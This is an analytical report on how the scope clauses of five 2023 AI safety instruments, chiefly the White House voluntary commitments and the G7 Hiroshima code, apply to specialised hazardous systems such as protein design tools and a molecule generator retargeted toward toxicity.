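# How five AI safety instruments of 2023 treated specialised hazardous AI systems

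## Specialised systems that can do serious harm, and how a rule decides which AI it covers

In 2023, governments produced five texts to manage the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies, the G7 group of industrial countries issued a code of conduct, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The European Union negotiated rules on general-purpose models for its AI Act, and the United Kingdom published a set of documents for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Each text has a scope clause that defines which AI systems the text covers.

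Public debate in 2023 centred on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A specialised AI system, often called narrow AI, does one task or a small set of related tasks, such as predicting the shape of a protein or playing Go. Most specialised systems are harmless, but a few could help someone make a weapon. Whether the 2023 texts cover those few depends on the wording of each scope clause.

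### A molecule generator set to favour toxicity

A much-cited example from 2022 began when a small drug-discovery company accepted an invitation to speak at a Swiss government conference series on developments in chemistry and biology relevant to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The organisers wanted to hear how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's researchers had worked on medicines for decades but had never considered this.

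The researchers owned a commercial molecule generator, a program that designs new chemical structures and normally avoids toxic ones. For the talk, they set it to favour toxicity. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and unfamiliar molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic. Sandbrink (2023) described the output in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* as blueprints for plausible new toxic chemicals.

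The researchers did not synthesise any of the molecules or assess whether anyone could. The toxicity figures were model predictions that had not been tested in a laboratory, and the researchers accepted that making a toxic substance still takes some expertise in chemistry or toxicology. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) dismissed the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons as an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. That objection has some force, since an attacker who can choose among known agents gains little from a longer list. But it does not refute the narrower finding that a program with a single skill, built for medicine, produced designs of military interest within hours of a change in its goal.

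### Tools that predict and design proteins

AI for biology raises similar worries. Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, introduced the term "biological design tool" for a system that learns from biological data and can help design proteins or other biological agents. People have since extended the term to systems that only predict. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, counts AlphaFold 2 among these tools, although it does not design anything.

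AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein's chain of amino acids folds. This is an old problem in biology, and knowing the shape helps to explain what the protein does. When Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) presented the system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, billions of protein sequences were known, but laboratories had worked out the shapes of only around 100,000 proteins, each taking months or years. AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and the aligned sequences of related proteins. It outputs the coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen and an estimate of how reliable the prediction is at each position in the chain. In a blind test in 2020, on structures that experimenters had solved but not yet disclosed, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96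 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångström). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångström.

RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, works in the opposite direction, from what the user wants to a protein. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program starts from random noise and removes it over some 200 steps until a realistic protein backbone remains. The user can specify, for example, a target that the new protein should bind to or a working fragment to build around. A separate program then finds amino acid sequences that should fold into the backbone. A protein of 100 amino acids can take as little as 11 seconds on a single graphics card. Watson and colleagues tested hundreds of designs in the laboratory. The measured structure of one, which attaches to a surface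 protein of the influenza virus, was nearly identical to the design.

Developers built RFdiffusion by retraining RoseTTAFold, an existing structure prediction program, so prediction tools and design tools can be technically close. The field has advanced since 2023. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers have used RFdiffusion to design proteins that bind to snake venoms. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* (Butcher, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Developers released almost as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

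A language model such as GPT-4 poses a different kind of risk, because a person with little training can ask it questions and get answers in ordinary words. Sandbrink argued that language models may lower the barriers to misusing biology by explaining existing knowledge and helping with troubleshooting. Biological design tools output coordinates or sequences, which are useful mainly to people with a laboratory and the skill to run it. The danger with these tools is that capable groups might use them to make something more harmful than they could have made before.

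Sandbrink expected language models and design tools to converge. Language models would serve as an interface to design tools and, after further training on biological data, might become the most powerful design tools themselves. In 2023 developers often published design tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to maintain because anyone with a copy can remove them. Sandbrink also called the risks "still largely speculative", so people drafting safety instruments in 2023 had little evidence for deciding how to treat specialised systems.

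### Four kinds of scope test

A rule can select the AI systems it covers by breadth, rank, danger or size. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered versions of all four criteria in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper, and found none fully satisfying.

Under a generality test, a rule covers an AI system only if the system can do many different tasks. The EU's negotiators built their rules for general-purpose models on this idea. But it is hard to say what counts as a task. RFdiffusion can design binding proteins, symmetrical assemblies and scaffolds for enzymes, and Watson and colleagues stress the generality of the method. Anyone outside biology would see only one task, designing proteins. Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking at whether the training data is broad, meaning that it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. A large collection of web pages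 would meet this definition, while a set of weather records would not. Anderljung and colleagues still thought such concepts might be too vague for a regulation.

A relative-frontier test compares a system with the best existing ones. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits its model-specific commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* addresses developers of "the most advanced AI systems". Because the industry keeps advancing, a model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next, even though its abilities and any harm it could do have stayed the same.

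A hazard test covers a system because of the harm it could do, however broad or narrow its abilities are. Of the four tests, it is the closest to the reason for having a rule, but it is also the hardest to apply in advance, because someone has to judge how likely a model is to have a dangerous capability before knowing whether the rule applies to it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that this "may be difficult to do".

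A compute threshold uses a number instead of judgement to decide which models a rule covers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold, and estimated that it might exceed the training compute of any model up to then. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and a company that can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply.

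A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The UK government's discussion paper cites research finding that each year better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for vision and language models. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, well under the threshold. A developer could also release a model just below the threshold for somebody else to train further. A more basic problem for specialised systems is that Anderljung and colleagues justified the threshold by the link between compute and capability in foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. That link gives little guidance on how much compute a dangerous protein model would need.

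Drafters can also combine a test of generality with a test of hazard. CNAS (2023), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, quotes the executive order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The model must apply across a wide range of contexts and must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A rule that requires a system to pass both tests leaves out a dangerous specialised system, which it would cover if passing either test were enough.

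The molecule generator of 2022 shows how a dangerous system can fail the first two tests. It only produces molecules, so it fails a generality test. It is not more powerful overall than GPT-4, which can write, translate and program, so it also fails a relative-frontier test like the White House's. A test that compared it only with other molecule generators might give a different result. Neither failure depends on how toxic its molecules are. A hazard test would probably cover it if someone thought to look for the hazard, which its own developers had not done before the Swiss invitation. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly miss it, since the company ran the program on an in-house server.

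### The source of the word "frontier"

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in the same month as the White House commitments. Its 24 authors came from AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from universities and research institutes. They defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A model must therefore pass both a generality test and a hazard test to be covered.

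"Frontier AI Regulation" singled out frontier models because dangerous capabilities can appear in them unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and capabilities spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft.

Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their definition, including any that might be just as dangerous as a frontier model. Their examples were models that optimise the toxicity of compounds, for which they cited the 2022 experiment, or the virulence of pathogens. They reasoned that developers of such models intend or at least foresee the harm, and that more targeted regulation may suit these models better. A footnote adds that existing laws should already cover the deliberate creation of a dangerous narrow model, and that if they do not, changing them would be "appropriate and urgent". The developer's intent or foresight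 would also make liability easier to establish. The definition still covers a foundation model that could become severely dangerous in one narrow field if someone fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further on specialised data.

The exclusion therefore assumed that other laws would cover what it left out. This reasoning fits a model built to find poisons. It fits less well when a developer builds a tool for medicine and someone else misuses it, which is the usual worry about biological design tools. The 2022 experiment falls between the two cases, because the researchers had built the generator to find drugs but then deliberately chose toxicity.

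The paper's third reason, rapid spread, also applies to at least one specialised system that the paper itself cites. Its examples of how AI capabilities spread include AlphaFold 2, which another group reproduced and released openly about two years after DeepMind announced it. The paper uses the toxic-molecule experiment as an example of what its definition leaves out, and elsewhere cites the result as a sign that the capability to design chemical weapons is "starting to emerge".

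They did not all agree on the definition. Some preferred to define frontier development as work towards new and broad capabilities, for instance by covering models that use more training compute than any already deployed. Regulators would then not have to assess danger first, but danger would no longer be part of the definition. The government texts that adopted the word "frontier" moved partly in that direction. The White House clause ranks models by overall power. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time, and says it draws on existing definitions from civil society and companies. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, also interpreted the White House's frontier models as general-purpose.

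### The five instruments by date

Only the executive order and the AI Act carried legal force, and the order lasted less than fifteen months.

- 21 July 2023, White House commitments: voluntary promises by seven companies, meant to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force.
- 25 October to 2 November 2023, UK summit documents: no legal force; they run from the discussion paper to the Bletchley Declaration, a political agreement that the UK government summarised in its chair's statement.
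- 30 October 2023, G7 code of conduct: "voluntary guidance", in the words of the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023).
- 30 October 2023, Executive Order 14110: binding on federal agencies, with reporting duties for companies, until President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, a date recorded in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
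- December 2023, political agreement on the EU AI Act: no legal force until its adoption as a binding regulation in 2024, the year under which *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites it.

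## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet issued that day, describes the meetings and consultations that came before the event. Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. The White House later held a second meeting about cybersecurity at the companies' request. Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June. The administration also consulted 20 other governments, including those of Japan and the United Kingdom.

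The scope clause begins by restricting itself to commitments that "mention particular models". Those commitments cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document that sets this limit gives five released models as examples of that frontier: four language models (OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan) and, specifically for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. A shorter fact sheet of the same date says the companies would test "their AI systems" before release, which sounds as if it covers all of them.

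### What each phrase admits and shuts out

Because of its opening phrase, the clause applies only to commitments about particular models. Five of the eight commitments contain words that refer back to it.

| Commitment | Words that refer to the scope clause |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, meaning attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour | "all major public releases of new models within scope" |
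| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | None |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned | "models in scope" |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | "systems within scope", though a company may instead add AI systems to an existing reward scheme |
| 5. Help users to recognise AI-generated audio and images | "publicly available systems within scope" |
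| 6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do | "all new significant model public releases within scope" |
| 7. Give priority to research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy | None |
| 8. Build frontier AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change | None |

The three commitments without such words could in principle extend to specialised systems, but only the second has much to do with weapons. The seventh concerns bias, privacy and the protection of children, and the eighth is a promise to use AI for good causes. In the second, the companies promised to work toward sharing information on "dangerous or emergent capabilities", whichever model has them. A signatory that found its protein model could design toxins could not easily cite the scope clause as a reason to stay silent. But the companies also promised to share this information through a forum on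 "frontier AI safety". Ee and O'Brien noted that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one five days later, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on the safe development of frontier models.

The White House did not define "generative models". In ordinary use, the term means models that produce something new, such as text, pictures or molecules. RFdiffusion and the molecule generator of 2022 both do that. AlphaFold 2 is harder to classify, because the structure it outputs is a prediction of the shape that a given protein already has. A program that only rates molecules for toxicity would not count as generative, even though the 2022 researchers used such predictions to identify which of their molecules were likely to be the most toxic.

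The rest of the clause is a strict relative-frontier test. A model must exceed the frontier, so GPT-4 and any model that only equalled it would be out of scope. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of generative models.

It is less clear what "current" means. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, which many ordinary models now exceed. If it refers to the date of each new release, the threshold keeps rising, and the commitments cover only models more powerful than any already released. The named products favour the first reading, but a company could defend either. The White House also did not provide a way to measure power, such as a set of benchmarks or a compute threshold. The date makes little difference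 for a specialised model, such as the molecule generator of 2022, because it is less powerful "overall" than the leading general models under either reading.

### The DALL-E 2 example

One of the White House's own examples, the image generator DALL-E 2, does not fit that account. On a single scale of overall power, DALL-E 2 would rank far below GPT-4, so any model that beat GPT-4 would also beat DALL-E 2, and there would have been no reason to name it. The drafters must have measured image generation separately. An image generator better than DALL-E 2 would therefore be in scope even if it could not produce text, so the July text covered at least one kind of specialised system.

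The same reasoning might bring a protein generator into scope. If the best image generator marks the frontier for images, the best protein generator could mark the frontier for proteins, and the commitments would cover a signatory's model that outperformed RFdiffusion. The drafters introduced their list of examples with "e.g." and "including", which leaves room for fields they did not mention. The fifth commitment lends this reading some support, because it covers audio as well as images even though the list includes no audio model. Unless audio also has its own frontier, a company could release a specialised voice generator without any duty to help people recognise its output.

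The word "overall", however, suggests that the commitments did not cover specialised models such as those for protein design. It could mean overall within a field, as it must for images, but the drafters spelled out that exception and made no other. The list also seems less open-ended than "e.g." suggests, since all five examples are commercial products of companies that signed. The phrase "industry frontier" fits such products but fits protein design rather badly, given that RFdiffusion came out of a university. The drafters also had a practical reason to name an image model, because the promise to mark AI-generated pictures would otherwise have missed most of the programs that made them. No commitment depended on including protein models in that way.

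The wording can be read to cover protein models, but the reading that excludes them is stronger. A signatory that wanted to keep a protein model out of scope could point to the word "overall", and the White House appointed nobody to settle the question. Davis Wright Tremaine repeated the DALL-E 2 example without drawing any conclusion from it.

### Weapons risks as a subject for testing

Under the first commitment, companies designing their red-teaming are to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a system could make it easier to develop, obtain or use a weapon. The same list includes cyber capabilities, the control of physical systems, self-replication and societal risks such as bias.

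These are subjects for testing, and the testing applies to major releases of models within scope. A company first decides whether its new model is more powerful than the frontier, and looks for weapons risks if it is. Otherwise the detailed testing regime does not apply, however dangerous the model might be. The short heading of the first commitment refers to red-teaming "models or systems" in areas including "bio", which someone could read as a wider promise. The scope clause seems to rule this out, because it covers commitments that mention particular models, and a commitment to test models is a clear example.

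A hazard test would reverse that order. The July text therefore reflects real concern about biological weapons, but it has no provision that would bring a specialised biological model into scope on the basis of its capabilities.

### How CNAS and GovAI read the clause

Commentators noticed the gap within days. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of staff comments dated 24 July, Tim Fist wrote that the commitments seemed not to apply to "more narrow-purpose systems" that lack GPT-4's breadth. He thought regulating narrow systems would also be important, but that voluntary pledges from the relevant companies would be "near impossible" to secure, because far more organisations can build a narrow system than a frontier one. The seven signatories, by contrast, included most of the organisations with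 the skills and supercomputers to develop frontier systems.

This explains why the White House did not seek pledges from every maker of biology software, but not why the seven companies that made the commitments promised nothing about their own specialised models. Google, whose DeepMind laboratory had built AlphaFold 2, was one of the seven and could have committed to testing its protein models without anyone else's signature.

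A second CNAS researcher, Caleb Withers, cited AlphaFold 2 and the toxic-molecule experiment to show how quickly AI was advancing in areas that matter for security. He welcomed the emphasis on outside testing because there was no straightforward way to find all the dangerous capabilities of "AI systems like these". On Fist's reading, the testing commitment would not have applied to AlphaFold 2 or to the system used in the toxic-molecule experiment.

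Ee and O'Brien, writing on the blog of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, treated the scope as settled and described it as "general-purpose", a term the White House document never uses. Most readers would probably have done the same, but the term turns a ranking by power into a test of generality and does not account for DALL-E 2. Ee and O'Brien were concerned about other omissions, namely how companies would decide whether to publish a model's weights and how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release.

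### The changed clause of September 2023

On 12 September, eight more companies signed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, and calls the commitments a bridge to government action. The eight commitments stayed much the same, but the scope clause changed. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model that is "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" the company itself has produced. It omits the earlier list of examples, which included DALL-E 2.

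The September clause probably differs because several of the new signatories were some way behind the leaders. A company that never overtook GPT-4 would have promised nothing about any particular model under the July clause. The September clause instead compares each company's new models with its own earlier ones.

Whether the clause covers a dangerous specialised tool would depend on what else its developer sells. Suppose a company makes only protein generators. A better protein generator would be more powerful than the company's most advanced model so far, and so would be in scope. If a company with a strong chatbot released the same protein generator, it would be compared with the chatbot and would probably be out of scope.

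None of the eight was a company of the first kind, so nobody had to settle this question. Other changes in the September text make the wider reading harder to support. The introduction referred to "AI technology" in general in July, but to "generative AI (foundation) model technology" in September. A model trained only on protein data would not usually count as a foundation model. The drafters also added that companies should attend to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This gives hazard a slightly larger role in the text, though again only in deciding what a company tests for. The September text does not mention whether the first seven companies adopted the new clause.

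### What a study of compliance measured

Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company with a low score may have kept its commitments without disclosing the work.

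The scope clause affected what the study could find. For indicators about a particular model, Wang and colleagues assessed only each company's flagship foundation model. They cited the September wording about a company's "most advanced model" and the flagship products named in July, but acknowledged that other models might also be in scope. Google's testing of a protein model therefore could not affect the company's score on those indicators, and the study contains almost no evidence about specialised biological systems.

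Even for flagship models, the evidence on weapons testing was thin. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed red-teaming that met the study's indicator for covering the listed risk areas. Amazon did not receive the point because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies credited with sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. For specialised systems, this result matters more than the others because information sharing is the only relevant commitment that does not depend on the scope clause.

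The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies with no audio or image models received full marks by default. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 out of 480. They attributed much of the disagreement to unclear wording and doubt about how the commitments applied to each company. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be more precise and that governments tailor them to what each company does.

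### Status in 2026

The text does not specify who decides when regulations on "substantially the same issues" have replaced the commitments, or whether a state law would count. This matters now that California has such a law, SB 53, and Anthropic has published a framework for complying with it. President Trump's rescission of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not undo the commitments, as Wang and colleagues pointed out. The commitments have no enforcement mechanism, although Davis Wright Tremaine observed in 2023 that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and has treated some broken public promises as such. That would be of little use against a company whose specialised model the commitments never covered.

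The commitments have since become less prominent. In March 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed them from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic's page matching its safety practices to related commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026, includes the G7 code of conduct and a White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse, but not the 2023 White House commitments.

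On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a later "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built on internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress, with no means of enforcement. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January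 2027. None of the three reports mentions a provision for specialised systems.

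## The G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct

G7 leaders (from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the advocacy group CAIDP, gives the process's purpose as discussing the opportunities and risks of generative AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also traces the launch to the rapid spread of generative models. Neither account mentions specialised scientific models as a reason.

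On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders issued a joint statement, a set of eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct with eleven actions. The principles and actions have almost the same headings, from finding and reducing risks to protecting personal data, but the code gives more detail under many of them, and only the code lists risks that developers should test for. Several actions, such as those on red-teaming, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content, resemble the White House commitments of July. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders called on developers of advanced AI to commit to applying the code and said they looked forward to the UK summit two days later.

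### The argument over "including"

The G7 addressed the code to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", which it described as "including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". The rest of the code shortens this to "advanced AI systems". Whether a specialised system can qualify depends mainly on how broadly one reads "including".

In ordinary English, "including" introduces examples rather than a complete list. If the G7 had wanted to cover only foundation models and generative systems, it could have named only those two. On this wide reading, the best protein structure predictor could count as one of the most advanced AI systems, even though it is not a foundation model and may not be generative. The clause does not require a system to be general-purpose, and it lacks the word "overall", which was the main obstacle to bringing protein models into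 the White House commitments.

Some specialised systems would fall under the code even if its list of covered systems were not open-ended. RFdiffusion is a generative AI system in the ordinary sense, and in 2023 it was among the most advanced of its kind.

The ninth action is for organisations to prioritise developing advanced AI systems to address the world's greatest challenges, such as global health. This gives the wide reading some further support, because protein models are an obvious way for AI to contribute to health and it would be odd if the term "advanced AI systems" excluded them. The support is modest, since general-purpose models can also help with medical research.

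The case for a narrow reading comes from the context. The leaders' statement refers to advanced AI systems, "in particular, foundation models and generative AI". Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in its *Documents of Achievement*, gives the same two examples in explaining why the G7 developed the code. Several actions are also written for products that the public uses directly. Developers should help people know when they are interacting with an AI system, watermark content and disclose how they handle "user prompts". These requests make little sense for a program that outputs the coordinates of atoms. Lawyers often interpret a general term by the examples beside it, and in 2023 most people asked for the most advanced AI systems would have named GPT-4 first.

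The text better supports the wide reading. The context shows which systems the leaders mostly had in mind, but "in particular" and "including" both imply that there are others. The requests that best fit chatbots also have qualifications such as "where technically feasible", so a protein model could be in scope without having to carry a watermark.

Even the wide reading covers only systems that are among the most advanced, so it is a relative-frontier test, though a developer may apply it within a single field. The molecule generator of 2022 may not have led its field, and producing thousands of toxic designs did not require it to.

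The G7 did not define "advanced", set a compute threshold or appoint a body to settle doubtful cases, so a developer could adopt the narrow reading without being overruled. The G7 called the code a "living document" and promised to update it as necessary, but the Japanese ministry still publishes it with its 2023 wording on scope.

### Weapons and cyber risks

The first action is for developers to test their systems before and after release. When designing those tests, they "commit to devote attention to" seven groups of risks, "as appropriate". The first group is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The G7 gives the example of advanced AI systems that could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" to developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. The White House's July list covered chemical, biological and radiological risks but not nuclear ones.

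The second item is offensive cyber capabilities, for which developers should consider how a system could help someone find weaknesses in software, exploit them or use them in an operation. The G7 added that such capabilities can also be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". It did not say this about the CBRN item, although predicting toxicity and designing proteins have equally clear peaceful uses. The other items include interference with critical infrastructure, self-replicating models, bias, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

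The code treats these hazards as things to test for, not as criteria for which systems it covers. The CBRN item applies to "advanced AI systems", so a system that could help someone make a weapon falls under it only if the developer has first decided that the system is advanced.

Once a system is in scope, its danger affects how much its developer should do. The G7 asked organisations to follow the actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", and to take particular care over documenting advanced systems that pose significant risks to safety and society. It also declared it unacceptable to develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that facilitate terrorism. None of these three provisions covers a specialised system that is dangerous but not advanced.

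The CBRN item's example, lower barriers, also fits chatbots better than biological design tools. Sandbrink associated that danger with language models, while the worry about design tools was that already capable groups would use them. The words "such as" allow the item to cover that danger too, but a laboratory that relied on the example alone might conclude that its tool raised no concern, because only trained biologists could use it.

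### What the code means for a university laboratory

The White House sought its commitments from companies, whereas the G7 wrote that organisations endorsing its code may include "entities from academia, civil society, the private sector, and/or the public sector". This matters for biological design tools because universities build some of the best ones, including RFdiffusion. The invitation to academia does not change which systems the code covers, but few universities could afford to train a leading foundation model in 2023, so it fits the wide reading somewhat better than the narrow one.

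Suppose a university laboratory is about to publish a new protein design tool, has endorsed the code and accepts that the tool is in scope. It should then:

- test the tool in a secure environment at several stages, using outside testers as well as its own staff, and give attention to CBRN risks
- publish a report on what it tested, what the tool can do and which uses are inappropriate
- share information about dangerous capabilities, as appropriate, with other developers and public authorities
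- protect unreleased model weights and set up a programme to detect insider threats
- watch for misuse after release and act on it.

Some of these measures would be strange in a laboratory of a dozen people, where the staff running an insider threat programme might also be the people it monitors. The laboratory could scale the measures down, since effort under the code need only be proportionate to the risk, but the laboratory would have to estimate that risk itself.

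The code does not forbid the laboratory from publishing the model openly. The security action is meant to prevent "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access, and a planned publication is neither. But open release would make the last item on the list very hard to carry out, because the laboratory cannot see what people do with their own copies.

A laboratory that does not endorse the code has no obligations under it, and one that does could still decide that a protein tool is not an advanced AI system. The code penalises neither choice, and the G7 did not ask universities, research funders or journals to require anything of the laboratories they deal with. The code is most likely to affect laboratories that already worry about misuse, some of which would have tested their tools anyway.

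### The OECD's reporting framework

For more than a year, organisations had no standard way to show that they followed the code. In March 2024, G7 ministers gave the task of monitoring it to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft reporting framework that summer. They included research institutions and academic bodies, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the final version in February 2025. Organisations answer 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD publishes the answers.

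An organisation may file with the OECD, whatever type of AI system it reports on, if it is in an OECD member country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues report that the OECD treats as "advanced" any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Both AlphaFold 2 and an email spam filter meet this definition. For reporting, the OECD's approach is therefore even broader than the wide reading of "including", because the word "advanced" no longer excludes any AI system.

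The wide definition attracted more kinds of organisation but did not draw attention to specialised science. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) reports interviews with staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file. Some of them thought the "broad and abstract definition" had helped the framework accommodate small language models, open-weight models and AI agents. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* also mentions smaller teams working on regional language models. Most of these systems are variations on the technology behind chatbots.

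The OECD's 2025 questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, does not prompt organisations to discuss specialised systems either. Organisations explain how they classify risks and test models, but no question covers whether a system is general or specialised. None mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, the first group on the code's own list, so an organisation can complete the form without discussing them. The OECD checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it does not assess the substance of the answers. It can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or for acting against its own report, but its grounds for removal do not mention leaving a system out.

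### Who has filed reports

By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from some 44 organisations, 25 in 2025 and 35 since the start of October 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have filed reports, as have several large Japanese technology and telecoms companies. Others came from the Paris transport operator RATP, the advertising company Criteo and a preparatory school in South Korea. Ubie, League and Excelya work in health care but do not mainly design molecules or proteins. None of the organisations is a university or is known mainly for developing specialised scientific models.

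At least two of the companies, including Google, develop such models alongside language models. The answers on risk in Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly concern "frontier models" and the applications built on them. Google says it evaluates these models for risks such as self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, harm to children and persuasion. AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, appears only in the final section, on benefits to society, where Google says scientists can use it through a free server or download its code and weights. Google does not describe assessing AlphaFold 3 for misuse in the report, though it may well have done so.

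The other is Preferred Networks, a Japanese company. Its corporate factbook lists the language model PLaMo and Matlantis, a program that simulates materials atom by atom. Preferred Networks' *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) links to a blog post and papers with information on the training data of one PLaMo model, and discusses plans for red-teaming language model products. It does not mention Matlantis or any risk from chemical or biological weapons.

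Both companies could choose what to write about. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 combined these with details of particular models, and one focused more on models. A company-wide answer can be accurate but contain no information about a particular model, such as a protein predictor.

Organisations also disagreed about whether the framework was for them. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed a report but marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. The OECD defines these systems so widely that a digital services company would find it hard to avoid deploying one. Bogen and colleagues also found that some specialised organisations that might have benefited saw the framework mainly as a forum for developers of foundation models. Their finding was about companies in narrow markets generally,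 not makers of biological tools in particular, but it suggests that the OECD's wide definition did not overcome the impression left by the G7's examples.

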